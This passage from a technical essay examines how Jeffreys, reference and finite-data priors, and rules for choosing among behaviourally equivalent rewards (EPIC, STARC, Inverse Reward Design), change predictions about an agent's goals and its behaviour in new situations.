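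This also causes trouble with the invisible directions. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all three runs doesn't change behaviour, so we can't make "the coin's reward" the parameter of interest until we set one run's reward to zero. If leaving the coin has reward zero, the coin's reward is the difference between taking it and leaving it, and the agent goes on half the time on average. If stopping has reward zero, the coin's reward is the difference between taking it and stopping, and the agent goes on three quarters of the time on average. The choice of zero has no effect on the Jeffreys prior, but it changes the behaviour predicted from the reference prior, even though no observation could show that one choice was right.

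Larger sets of actions raise the same issue within a single state. We kept each state's action probabilities in one group, which treats the actions alike. If we instead take three actions one at a time, their average probabilities become ½, ¼ and ¼, and the action we put first gets the ½. Berger and colleagues consider this natural when the outcomes already have an order, such as grades or survival times, but an agent's actions usually have no such order.

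### Whether the order is only a convention

Many statisticians would accept all this without much worry. Kass and Wasserman recount that Harold Jeffreys came to think of default priors as conventions that scientists could settle by international agreement, like units of measurement. Bernardo similarly treats a reference prior as a standard against which scientists can compare conclusions based on their own beliefs, and nobody has to believe the prior itself. He also cites a 1973 result by Dawid, Stone and Zidek that no single "noninformative" prior can give consistent answers to every question about a model. On this view, we should expect the prior to depend on the question.

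A convention does little harm if the data soon outweigh it. Suppose $a$ leads to ten further choices, and the agent takes $a$ in 90 of 100 runs. We then estimate the probability of $a$ as 0.901 under the Jeffreys prior and 0.896 under the ordered prior, although the two priors gave 0.92 and 0.50 before any data. In this respect, the order matters less than the distribution within a class, which no data from the same environment can outweigh.

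However, the choice of question can still matter after a lot of data. In an example from Bernardo, zoologists examine 225 turtles at random on an island and find that all of them differ from mainland turtles in the same way. They want to know whether every turtle on the island has this trait. If there are 10,000 turtles and we start with a uniform prior on the number with the trait, then after seeing the data, the probability that they all have it is only 2.3%. If we instead make "all or not all" the parameter of interest, each answer gets a prior probability of 50%, and the same data raise the probability of "all" to 99.6%. We would face the same choice if we had watched an agent behave well in 225 situations, drawn at random from 10,000, and wanted to know whether it would behave well in all of them.

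A prior over goals is supposed to be useful before we have watched the agent, which is when the appeal to convention is weakest. Bernardo says that a reference prior is a technical device for deriving a posterior, and that only the posterior can be interpreted as a probability. Kass and Wasserman warn against trusting any default prior when there are few data relative to the number of parameters, and the problem is worst when there are no data. So an argument about the likely goals of AI systems can't treat either 50% or 92% as the probability that the agent will keep going.

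Berger and colleagues looked for a single prior that would work for all the quantities in a model at once. In their *Rejoinder to Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015), they write that after many years of work they concluded they would not find a general solution. They also say they know of no model with several parameters for which they would recommend the Jeffreys prior. One of their examples has 1,000 possible outcomes and three observations, two of which are the same. If these were an agent's choices among 1,000 actions, the Jeffreys prior would give only a 0.5% chance that the agent next takes the action seen twice. A Dirichlet prior with every parameter equal to 1/1000 gives 50%, which seems much more sensible. Grouping by state doesn't help, because it leaves the prior for a single choice unchanged.

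They first recommend looking for a prior that is the reference prior for every natural parameter of the model. The restriction to natural parameters matters because they also describe a model in which an odd set of parameters shares a reference prior that performs badly. If the natural parameters of an agent are its action probabilities in each state, the recommendation supports the ordered prior, and the preference for keeping options open disappears. But if we want a prior over goals, the natural parameters are presumably the things the agent might care about, and at the fork different comparisons between them give different priors. Choosing an order is then a judgement about which parts of the goal matter. The Jeffreys prior also involves that judgement, because it puts every part in the same group, and the agent's apparent preference for keeping its options open depends on that choice.

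## Limited data and directions that hardly affect behaviour

The Jeffreys prior and Bernardo's ordered priors both suit an observer who will eventually have unlimited data, enough to detect any effect on behaviour, however small. Real observers watch an agent for a limited time, and some parts of its goal may affect its behaviour too rarely for them to notice.

Directions that hardly affect behaviour need different treatment from those that don't affect it at all. Potential shaping has length zero, so it disappears when we collapse each behaviour class to a point. A direction that hardly affects behaviour has a small positive length, so it remains and has full weight in the Jeffreys prior. At the fork, for example, the prior was the same whether the door always opens or opens once in a million tries.

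Suppose we watch 100 runs, and the agent tries the one-in-a-million door half the time. The Fisher length of a binary choice is $\pi$ times the square root of the number of times we expect to see it. For the choice in the room, an agent that never takes the coin is therefore about 0.02 standard deviations from one that always does. We have almost no chance of telling even these two agents apart, but the room still changes the prior on what the agent does at the door.

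### A long cone

Mattingly and colleagues use a cone to explain how this happens. The cone is 50 standard deviations long, and the coordinate $\vartheta$ runs from 0 to 1 along its length. At each point along the length, $n$ other directions form a sphere of diameter $\vartheta$, at most one standard deviation across. An experiment can measure $\vartheta$ well but reveals almost nothing about the position on the sphere.

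The Jeffreys prior is proportional to volume, and the volume of a thin slice of the cone is proportional to $\vartheta^n$. Normalising gives the density along the long direction:

$$p(\vartheta) = (n+1)\,\vartheta^n.$$

The last tenth of the cone's length contains 10% of the probability with no thin directions, 47% with five, and 94% with 25.

*Far from Asymptopia* (Abbott and Machta, 2023) compares this tapering shape with one whose thin directions have constant width. If all the widths are far below one standard deviation, no feasible experiment can distinguish the two shapes. Yet with five thin directions, the prior on $\vartheta$ is flat for the constant-width shape and rises as $\vartheta^5$ for the tapering one. The paper also shows how this affects an estimate. If there are $n$ thin directions and we measure a position $x$ standard deviations from the tip, the tapering shape's prior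 pulls our estimate towards the thick end by roughly $n/x$ standard deviations. For $n=25$ and $x=10$, the exact shift is about 2.1.

The fork with an unreliable door behaves in much the same way. If we put ten binary choices behind the one-in-a-million door and watch 100 runs, the choice at the door is 31 standard deviations long. Each of the ten later choices is at most 0.03 long, and its length shrinks to zero as the agent's probability of trying the door falls to zero. These ten choices make the Jeffreys prior favour agents that try the door, with an average probability of 11/12 of trying it, even though we would almost certainly never see any of the ten.

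### Sums of exponential decays

Abbott and Machta tested how much damage this can do in a model with many parameters. Imagine a radioactive source containing $d$ isotopes in equal amounts, each with an unknown decay rate $k_\mu$. The signal at time $t$ is

$$y_t = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{\mu=1}^{d} e^{-k_\mu t}.$$

The simulated data covered 26 observation times between 1 and 5, with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The posterior from the Jeffreys prior fitted these data reasonably well when the model had three isotopes, but lay more than 20 standard deviations away from them when it had 26.

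The cause is that nearly all the volume lies where the thin directions are widest. It is not overfitting, since the extra decay rates hardly change the curves the model can produce. When Abbott and Machta drew a million samples from the 26-parameter prior, all of them fell in a small region of possible curves. Under this prior, the experiment would yield on average less than one bit of information about the parameters. A simple log-normal prior on each decay rate did better, though they did not choose it on any strong principle.

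More data would eventually make the Jeffreys prior appropriate, because repeating an experiment $M$ times multiplies every length by $\sqrt{M}$. But the 26-parameter model would need an estimated $10^{26}$ repetitions before its thinnest direction was one standard deviation long, which at one repetition per second would take more than a hundred million times the age of the universe.

### Whether reward models have this shape

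The decay model and the enzyme reactions that Abbott and Machta also study are physical models. Whether reward models have the same geometry is an empirical question that researchers have only partly answered. Nobody appears to have measured the widths for a realistic reward model.

Researchers call a model *sloppy* if a few combinations of parameters control most of its predictions and the rest hardly matter. As a rule of thumb, *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) counts a model as sloppy if the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, computed for the logarithms of the parameters, is less than about a thousandth of the largest. But *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) points out that a linear change of parameters can turn the Fisher matrix into any positive definite matrix without changing the predictions. A safer test measures the full width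 of the model in each direction, in standard deviations.

In the house and garden example, let the reward be $\theta_1$ times the place reward plus $\theta_2$ times the crossing reward, with $\lambda = 1$. For discount factor $\gamma$, the log-odds of choosing the garden are $\gamma\theta_1 + (1-\gamma)\theta_2$. Suppose we watch 100 choices with $\gamma = 0.5$ and 100 with $\gamma = 0.51$. Near indifference, one eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ is 10,000 times the other. If we use the two log-odds as coordinates instead, the eigenvalues are equal.

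The widths depend on which rewards we allow. If the weights can be any size, a large enough difference between them will show up in behaviour, so neither width is small. If both weights must lie between −1 and 1, raising them together from one limit to the other covers about 14 standard deviations, while raising one and lowering the other covers only 0.2. The Jeffreys prior still takes this second direction into account. Because the second direction is widest when the weights sum to zero, the prior gives a 77% probability that the sum lies between −1 and 1. If both discount factors were exactly 0.5, the second direction would not affect behaviour at all, and the probability would be 52%.

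A similar problem arises when the environments differ in their dynamics. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures the difference between two sets of transition probabilities by angles between subspaces of rewards. If the transition probabilities are close, all the angles are small, and a reward learned from both may transfer poorly to a third environment. Villin and colleagues find a related limit for an observer who can choose the environments. Their guarantee applies only once the information about the least-informed visible direction exceeds a threshold that grows as the fourth power of the length of a run.

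There is also some evidence against a long tail of reward directions that hardly affect behaviour. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulates random transition matrices with 900 and 2,500 states and subtracts the identity matrix from each. In the resulting matrices, one singular value is zero and the rest are near 1. However, these are not Fisher matrices, and they leave out how often the agent visits each state. Random transitions also tend to spread visits fairly evenly, whereas an environment with rarely opened doors has directions that hardly affect behaviour, whatever its other dynamics.

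Rewards computed by neural networks are more likely to be sloppy. In *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019) studied wide networks with random weights, including classifiers with softmax outputs, which have the same form as Boltzmann choice probabilities. They found that a few eigenvalues of the Fisher information metric were very large and the others were much smaller. These eigenvalues were calculated with respect to the network's weights, so they don't determine how wide the model is. The networks also weren't choosing actions over time.

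### A prior for the data we expect

As a remedy, Abbott and Machta maximise the mutual information for the amount of data we expect to collect, rather than for unlimited data as Bernardo did. They say earlier statisticians knew of this finite version but used it only to prove that the limit exists.

Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of data that we expect under the prior, averaged over all parameters, and define

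$$f(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(x\mid\theta)\,\|\,p(x)\right).$$

The mutual information $I$ is the average of $f$ under the prior. If $f$ were greater than $I$ at some parameter value, moving probability there would increase $I$. So under the optimal prior, $f$ equals $I$ wherever the prior has probability and is no greater than $I$ anywhere else. With finite data, $f$ is usually a smooth curve that reaches its maximum only at isolated points, so the optimal prior puts all its probability on those points, which Mattingly and colleagues call atoms.

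Suppose we will see an agent make one choice between two actions. The prior that maximises the information we expect to gain puts half its probability on an agent that always takes the first action and half on one that always takes the second. Under this prior we expect to learn one bit, compared with 0.44 bits under the Jeffreys prior.

For a Boltzmann-rational agent, these two policies require reward gaps of $+\infty$ and $-\infty$, so no prior on finite rewards reaches the maximum. Gaps of $\pm 8\lambda$ already give 0.996 bits, and larger gaps always give slightly more. If we capped the rewards, the atoms would move to the cap, and we would have to set the cap ourselves, which the Jeffreys prior for the agent's choice did not require.

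When we will observe two choices, the conditions on $f$ give a third atom, at the indifferent agent. This agent gets $2/17$ of the probability, about 12%, and each deterministic agent gets 44%. With this prior we expect to learn 1.09 bits from the two choices, compared with 0.70 under the Jeffreys prior.

More observations add atoms between the extremes. Communication engineers study the same problem when they compute the capacity of a binomial channel. *Binomial Channel* (Zieder, Favano and colleagues, 2024) proves that the optimal prior for $n$ observations is unique. *An Improved Lower Bound on Support Size of Capacity-Achieving Inputs* (2026) proves that the number of atoms grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{n\log\log n}$, while the best upper bound it cites is of order $n/2$. Numerical results from Mattingly and colleagues suggest that the number grows as about $n^{2/3}$, between the two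 bounds. At that rate, the gaps between atoms eventually become smaller than the observer's margin of error, and the prior approaches the Jeffreys prior.

Finding the atoms is difficult when there are many parameters. In *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021) propose an approximation that is easier to sample. To sample from it, we draw a possible data set with probability proportional to its likelihood under the parameters that fit it best, and take those parameters as the sample. For two binary choices, this gives the three atoms weights of 40%, 20% and 40% instead of the exact 44%, 12% and 44%, and we would expect to learn 1.07 bits instead of 1.09.

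### Situations the observer rarely sees

We can work out the optimal prior exactly for a single run at the fork. Suppose the door opens with probability $o$ and leads to ten binary choices. For one run, the best prior uses only deterministic agents, because a random agent's behaviour is a mixture of theirs and tells us less. Let $t$ be the probability of the agents that try the door. If all the policies behind the door are equally likely, the expected information in bits is

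$$I(t) = -t\log_2 t - (1-t)\log_2(1-t) + 10\,o\,t.$$

The first two terms are the information from the agent's choice at the door. The last is the ten bits we learn if the agent tries the door and it opens. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$t = \frac{2^{10\,o}}{1+2^{10\,o}}.$$

| Chance that the door opens | Average probability of trying it, optimal prior for one run | Same, Jeffreys prior |
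|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 92% |
| 0.01 | 52% | 92% |
| 0.000001 | 50% | 92% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

Under the optimal prior, the choices behind the door gradually lose their influence as the probability of seeing them falls, whereas the Jeffreys prior changes abruptly when that probability reaches zero. In 100 runs with the one-in-a-million door, the ten choices could add at most 0.001 bits, so they would matter little. They start to matter after roughly a million runs.

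When the door always opens, however, the optimal prior for one run favours keeping options open even more strongly than the Jeffreys prior does. All the later choices are visible, and the prior counts the possible runs, nearly all of which begin by trying the door. The finite-data prior removes the influence of options that we won't see the agent use, but it still favours keeping visible options open.

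The same calculation applies to an AI that we deploy only if it behaves well in training. Suppose a well-behaved AI has a 1% chance of reaching a choice among ten actions in deployment. The average probability of good behaviour in training is then 50.6% under the prior calculated for a single observed run, compared with 91% under the Jeffreys prior.

This doesn't tell us how the AI will behave once deployed. Quinn and colleagues explain that the prior's atoms along a short direction lie only at the ends. If a door hardly ever opens, the prior therefore contains only agents that always take the coin behind it and agents that never do. Quinn and colleagues defend such extremes by comparison with quantum electrodynamics, which sets the strength of every force except electromagnetism to zero. That assumption is false, but it hardly affects the experiments the theory describes. The defence is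 weaker for goals, because the situations we rarely observe may be the ones we most want to predict.

### The length of the watch

The true value may lie between the atoms of a discrete prior, and Mattingly and colleagues accept that the prior very probably excludes it. Quinn and colleagues argue that, along a direction we can measure well, this is no worse than rounding a measurement to a sensible number of digits. They add that we shouldn't reuse the same atoms after collecting more data, because the prior has to match all the data we will ever use.

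That makes the prior depend on how many choices we plan to observe. Suppose an agent takes the first of two actions, and we want the probability that it would do so again. Under the prior for one choice, the probability is 100%, so if the agent then took the second action, every hypothesis the prior allows would be ruled out. Under the prior for two choices, the probability is 94%. Under the Jeffreys prior, which corresponds to an unlimited number of choices, it is 75%.

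An observer who decides to watch for longer therefore has to replace the prior, not just update on the new data. The Jeffreys prior also has to change when the experiment changes, as Quinn and colleagues point out, but not when we repeat the same experiment. The finite-data prior lacks this property because it avoids counting what we can't see. With ten choices behind a door that opens once in a hundred tries, the agent tries the door 52% of the time on average under the prior for someone who plans to watch one run, and 92% under the prior for someone who plans to watch forever. The agent's goal doesn't depend on our plans, so the two figures can't both be reasonable beliefs about it.

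## Spreading probability among rewards with the same behaviour

The priors so far, whether for limited or unlimited data, assign probability to behaviour. To turn one into a prior over rewards, we also have to divide each behaviour class's probability among the rewards in it. We can't learn how to divide it from behaviour in the same environment, but the choice can matter because rewards in the same class may predict different behaviour in a new environment.

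In the house and garden, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the agent chooses the garden 62% of the time. Let $x$ be the reward for going out to the garden and $y$ the reward for going back in. By Cao and colleagues' formula, the other two rewards must then be

$$r(\text{stay in the house}) = \frac{2x+y-1}{3}, \qquad r(\text{stay in the garden}) = \frac{x+2y+1}{3}.$$

Any $x$ and $y$ give a reward in the class, so the class is an infinite plane. The place reward is at $x=0$, $y=1$, and the crossing reward is at $x=1$, $y=-1$.

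If someone locks the door while the agent is in the house, only the immediate rewards affect its choice, and its log-odds of trying the door are $(x-y+1)/3$. The probability is 50% for the place reward and 73% for the crossing reward, as found earlier. Other rewards in the class can give any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

### Why "uniform" fails

A uniform distribution on the plane would give every unit square in a grid the same probability. The total would be infinite if that probability were positive and zero if it were zero. Since the total must be 1, no uniform probability distribution on the class exists. Lazzati and Metelli run into the same problem when they try to average over all rewards that fit an expert's behaviour, because the integral diverges.

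The usual fix is a cut-off, but then we have to decide what to cut off.

| Uniform over the class, with | Average probability of trying the locked door | Chance that the agent tries it less than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Every reward between −1 and 1 | 58% | 14% |
| Every reward between −10 and 10 | 54% | 45% |
| Both soft values between −5.4 and 5.4 | 57% | 41% |

The bound of 5.4 is the smallest that Lazzati and Metelli's formula allows here if their set must contain every reward table with entries between −1 and 1.

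### Choosing a single reward

Many methods avoid the problem by putting all of a class's probability on one member. Each rule in this table picks a reward from the same class.

| Rule | Stay in house | Go to garden | Stay in garden | Go to house | Tries the locked door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the policy | −0.97 | −0.47 | −0.47 | −0.97 | 62% |
| EPIC's canonical reward | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 62% |
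| Smallest sum of squares | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 60% |
| Staying put is worth zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 73% |
| Only the current place matters, and the house is worth zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The log-policy reward is easy to estimate because estimating it doesn't require knowing the environment's dynamics. But it attributes every choice to a preference for the action itself. Lazzati and Metelli note that earlier work found it could lead to errors in new environments.

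Economists more often fix the reward of one action in each state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2026), by van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, shows that this is a special case of fixing the average reward under some reference policy. Any such rule selects exactly one member of the class. The choice is sometimes justified, for instance when one action is to walk away and get nothing. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) warns that setting an action's payoff to zero without such a reason is "not innocuous", because it can change predictions about new circumstances.

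EPIC, a distance between rewards from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), starts with the average reward $m(s)$ for taking a random action in state $s$ and landing in a random state. Let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over random states. EPIC replaces each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m.$$

The user chooses the distributions of the random states and actions, and the table uses uniform ones. Shaping $R$ with a potential $\Phi$ changes the first term by $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, and the changes in the other terms cancel this exactly. Rewards that differ only by shaping therefore end up at the same point.

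The smallest reward comes from *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a family of distances designed to improve on EPIC. These distances require a representative that removes both shaping and redistribution, and the paper proves that every class has a unique smallest member under any weighted sum of squares. Which member is smallest depends on the weights, and so on a choice of coordinates, as the cut-offs did. If we weight the two rewards for staying put much more heavily than the others, the smallest reward approaches the crossing reward, and the predicted probability of trying the door rises from 60% towards 73%.

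### STARC and the Fisher metric

STARC rescales every representative to a standard size, so the place reward and ten times the place reward are at distance zero. But at a fixed temperature of 1, an agent with the place reward chooses the garden 62% of the time, and an agent with the larger reward chooses it 99.3% of the time. The Fisher distance between the two rewards over one observed choice is 1.16, more than a third of the maximum of $\pi$.

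STARC is for someone who learns a reward and then optimises it as hard as possible, in which case the reward's scale is irrelevant. Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance bounds the worst-case loss from above and below, up to constants. They also compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, and found that the loss from optimising the wrong reward had a correlation of 0.86 with a STARC distance and 0.78 with EPIC. The Fisher metric is for someone who wants to tell noisy agents apart, and the reward's scale is easy to see in how such agents behave.

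STARC's normalised reward is therefore a poor representative for a prior at a known temperature, because dividing a reward by its length usually moves it into another class. For example, the smallest reward in the table has length 0.45, and scaling it up to length 1 would make the agent choose the garden 75% of the time instead of 62%. If the temperature is unknown, rescaling can't be detected from behaviour either, so this objection no longer applies.

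Every STARC distance is within a constant factor of every other, so the choice of representative matters little when measuring distance. However, that choice can fully determine the prediction of what the agent does at a locked door.

### Averaging over a class

Lazzati and Metelli keep many rewards from each class and average over them. For a soft-optimal agent, they keep the rewards whose soft value $v(s)$ lies between $-C$ and $C$ in every state. In Cao and colleagues' formula, changing the policy changes only the term $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$. This shifts the set without changing its shape, so every policy gets a set of equal volume, provided no action probability is below some minimum. Bounding the rewards themselves doesn't guarantee equal volumes. The volumes can also differ if we carry the sets over to another environment.

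Equal volumes within classes do not give a neutral prior across classes. For a single choice between two actions, a uniform distribution over all the rewards that Lazzati and Metelli keep is flat in the log-odds, with a cut-off set by their bound on the advantages. With that bound at $10\lambda$, it is essentially the flat log-odds prior from the coin example, which gave a 78% chance that one side comes up over 90% of the time. They offer the distribution only as a way to choose a policy once the expert's behaviour is known, not as a belief about where experts' rewards come from. Combining their distribution within each class with the Jeffreys prior across classes would give a proper prior over rewards, though it would still depend on $C$.

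Since the bounds are symmetric, $v$ averages to zero and the average reward is again the log-policy reward, whatever the value of $C$. Lazzati and Metelli call such averages reward centroids. They prove that planning with the average reward minimises the average loss, because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. So to choose a policy on the agent's behalf, we need only the mean of the distribution inside the class.

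The average reward alone is not enough to predict the agent's behaviour. At the locked door, an agent with the average reward would try the handle 62% of the time. Averaging the predictions of all the rewards with soft values between −5.4 and 5.4 gives 57%, and the spread of those predictions gives a 12% chance that the agent tries the handle less than a tenth of the time.

Lazzati and Metelli also tested their method in a simulated new environment. They took an expert's behaviour on a grid of 100 squares and reversed the arrow actions, so that "left" moved right. The policies planned from the average reward mostly tended to repeat the expert's actions. We should expect this from a reward for actions, but it is the wrong generalisation if the expert was trying to reach a particular place.

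### Preferring simple rewards

Another approach is to assume that real goals are simple. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that can change at every step before a deadline, a setting where each class of rewards with the same behaviour is especially large. One method looks for the reward that changes the fewest times, and they prove that a fast algorithm finds it exactly. The other looks for rewards that combine as few features as possible. This problem is harder, so they minimise a standard substitute for the number of features.

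They tested both methods on a grid of 25 squares. In the switching experiment, the true reward changed five times in 50 steps. The algorithm found all five changes when given the exact policy or 8 million recorded runs, but only about one when given 200,000 runs. For the other method, they built a reward from two features, a home and a source of water, and transferred the learned reward to grids with walls or sticky squares. It predicted the agent's behaviour there almost as well as the true reward did, and better than two older methods.

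These are the most encouraging transfer results among the proposals here, but the true rewards were simple in exactly the way the methods assumed. If the assumption is right, it supplies information that behaviour doesn't. Simplicity also depends on how we describe the reward. In the house and garden, suppose we prefer the reward with the most zeros. No reward in the class has three zeros, but six have two, including the place reward and the crossing reward. The predictions of these six for the locked door range from 50% to 73%.

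### Searching without choosing

Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, look for many rewards that explain the same demonstrations instead of choosing one. Testing a reward takes a lot of computation because it requires working out its policy, so they use each test to predict how well similar rewards would explain the demonstrations. This requires a measure of similarity under which equivalent rewards count as the same.

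For a demonstrated run $\tau$, they draw a set $\mathcal{F}$ of random runs with the same start and length, and compute

$$\rho(R) = \frac{\exp(R(\tau))}{\exp(R(\tau)) + \sum_{\tau'\in\mathcal{F}}\exp(R(\tau'))},$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total discounted reward of the run. Shaping adds nearly the same amount to every total, so it cancels. What remains depends on where a run ends, and it shrinks as runs get longer. Between the place reward and the crossing reward, it is at most 0.002 after ten steps. With several demonstrations, each reward becomes a list of such numbers, and equivalent rewards share almost the same list.

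This is a practical version of collapsing each class to a point. Testing one reward then gives information about all its equivalents. The method returns a set of candidates without assigning them probabilities within their class, which seems to me the right output when nothing else is known.

### Inverse Reward Design

The closest stated precedent for a uniform rule within classes is *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). In its setting, an engineer writes a robot's reward with certain training environments in mind. The written reward, or proxy, may omit things that never came up, such as lava. The paper proposes that the robot treat two rewards as "equally likely" if they would produce similar behaviour in training, whichever one the engineer wrote.

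Let $w$ be the weights of the true reward and $\tilde w$ those of the proxy. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature totals that a robot with the proxy collects in training. The model assumes that engineers tend to write proxies that work well in training:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w) = \frac{\exp\left(w^{\top}\tilde\phi/\lambda_D\right)}{Z(w)},$$

where $\lambda_D$ says how error-prone the engineer is and $Z(w)$ sums the numerator over all possible proxies. The proxy enters only through $\tilde\phi$, its behaviour in training. An engineer who wrote −5 for lava and one who wrote 0 would give the robot the same evidence if training contained no lava.

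The likelihood is equally indifferent to the true weight on lava. Without lava in training, its feature total is zero under every proxy, so changing its weight affects neither the numerator nor $Z(w)$. Adding the same amount to the value of every run multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(w\mid\tilde w) \propto P(\tilde w\mid w)\,P(w),$$

and two rewards that differ only in these ways keep whatever odds the prior $P(w)$ gave them. They are equally likely afterwards only if they were equally likely before. Inverse Reward Design thus supplies a good reason not to read the proxy literally, but it doesn't supply the distribution inside a class.

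Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this spread to make the robot cautious, by having it plan for the worst reward among samples from the posterior. In their tests, robots that optimised the proxy reward as written often crossed the lava, while the cautious ones mostly avoided it when the features identified each terrain. The same caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

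Worst-case planning also needs a zero point for the features. If we set the features of one action to zero, the robot picks that action unless the other scores higher under every sampled reward. Shifting all features by a constant doesn't affect behaviour in training, but it can change the cautious robot's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several zero points and got the best results with the average features from training.

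### Which differences can matter

Some predictions are the same for every reward in a class, so they don't require a distribution within the class. One is the difference in value between two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Van der Laan and colleagues show that another is how the agent would behave if it lost some of its options or became more or less random. For example, suppose the agent can no longer choose to leave the house once it is inside. An agent in the garden then stays there 78% of the time under both the place reward and the crossing reward.

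According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), economists have shown that the choice of representative also doesn't bias predictions about adding a known amount to the agent's payoffs, though it does bias predictions about new transition probabilities or a new discount factor. Removing the option of leaving is therefore different from locking the door. Locking the door changes where an action leads, so the shaping, which had no effect on the choice before, now affects it.

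Even adding a constant to every reward changes the agent's behaviour once it can end the run. Suppose we offer the agent in the house a single chance to stop for good, with no further reward. Its log-odds of going on equal the soft value of the house, which we could not infer from its earlier behaviour. It goes on 88% of the time under the place reward or the crossing reward, 50% under the log-policy reward, and 11% under the place reward minus 2 at every step.

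*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) argues that a prediction of this kind is ill-posed if it has a single answer only because someone picked one reward to represent the class. An alternative is to state a bound on the rewards and report the range of predictions. If all four rewards lie between −1 and 1, the agent tries the locked door between 42% and 73% of the time, and it turns down the offer to stop between 49% and 95% of the time. A distribution over the rewards in the class would replace each range with one number, but if that number were wrong, no amount of observation in the original environment could correct it.
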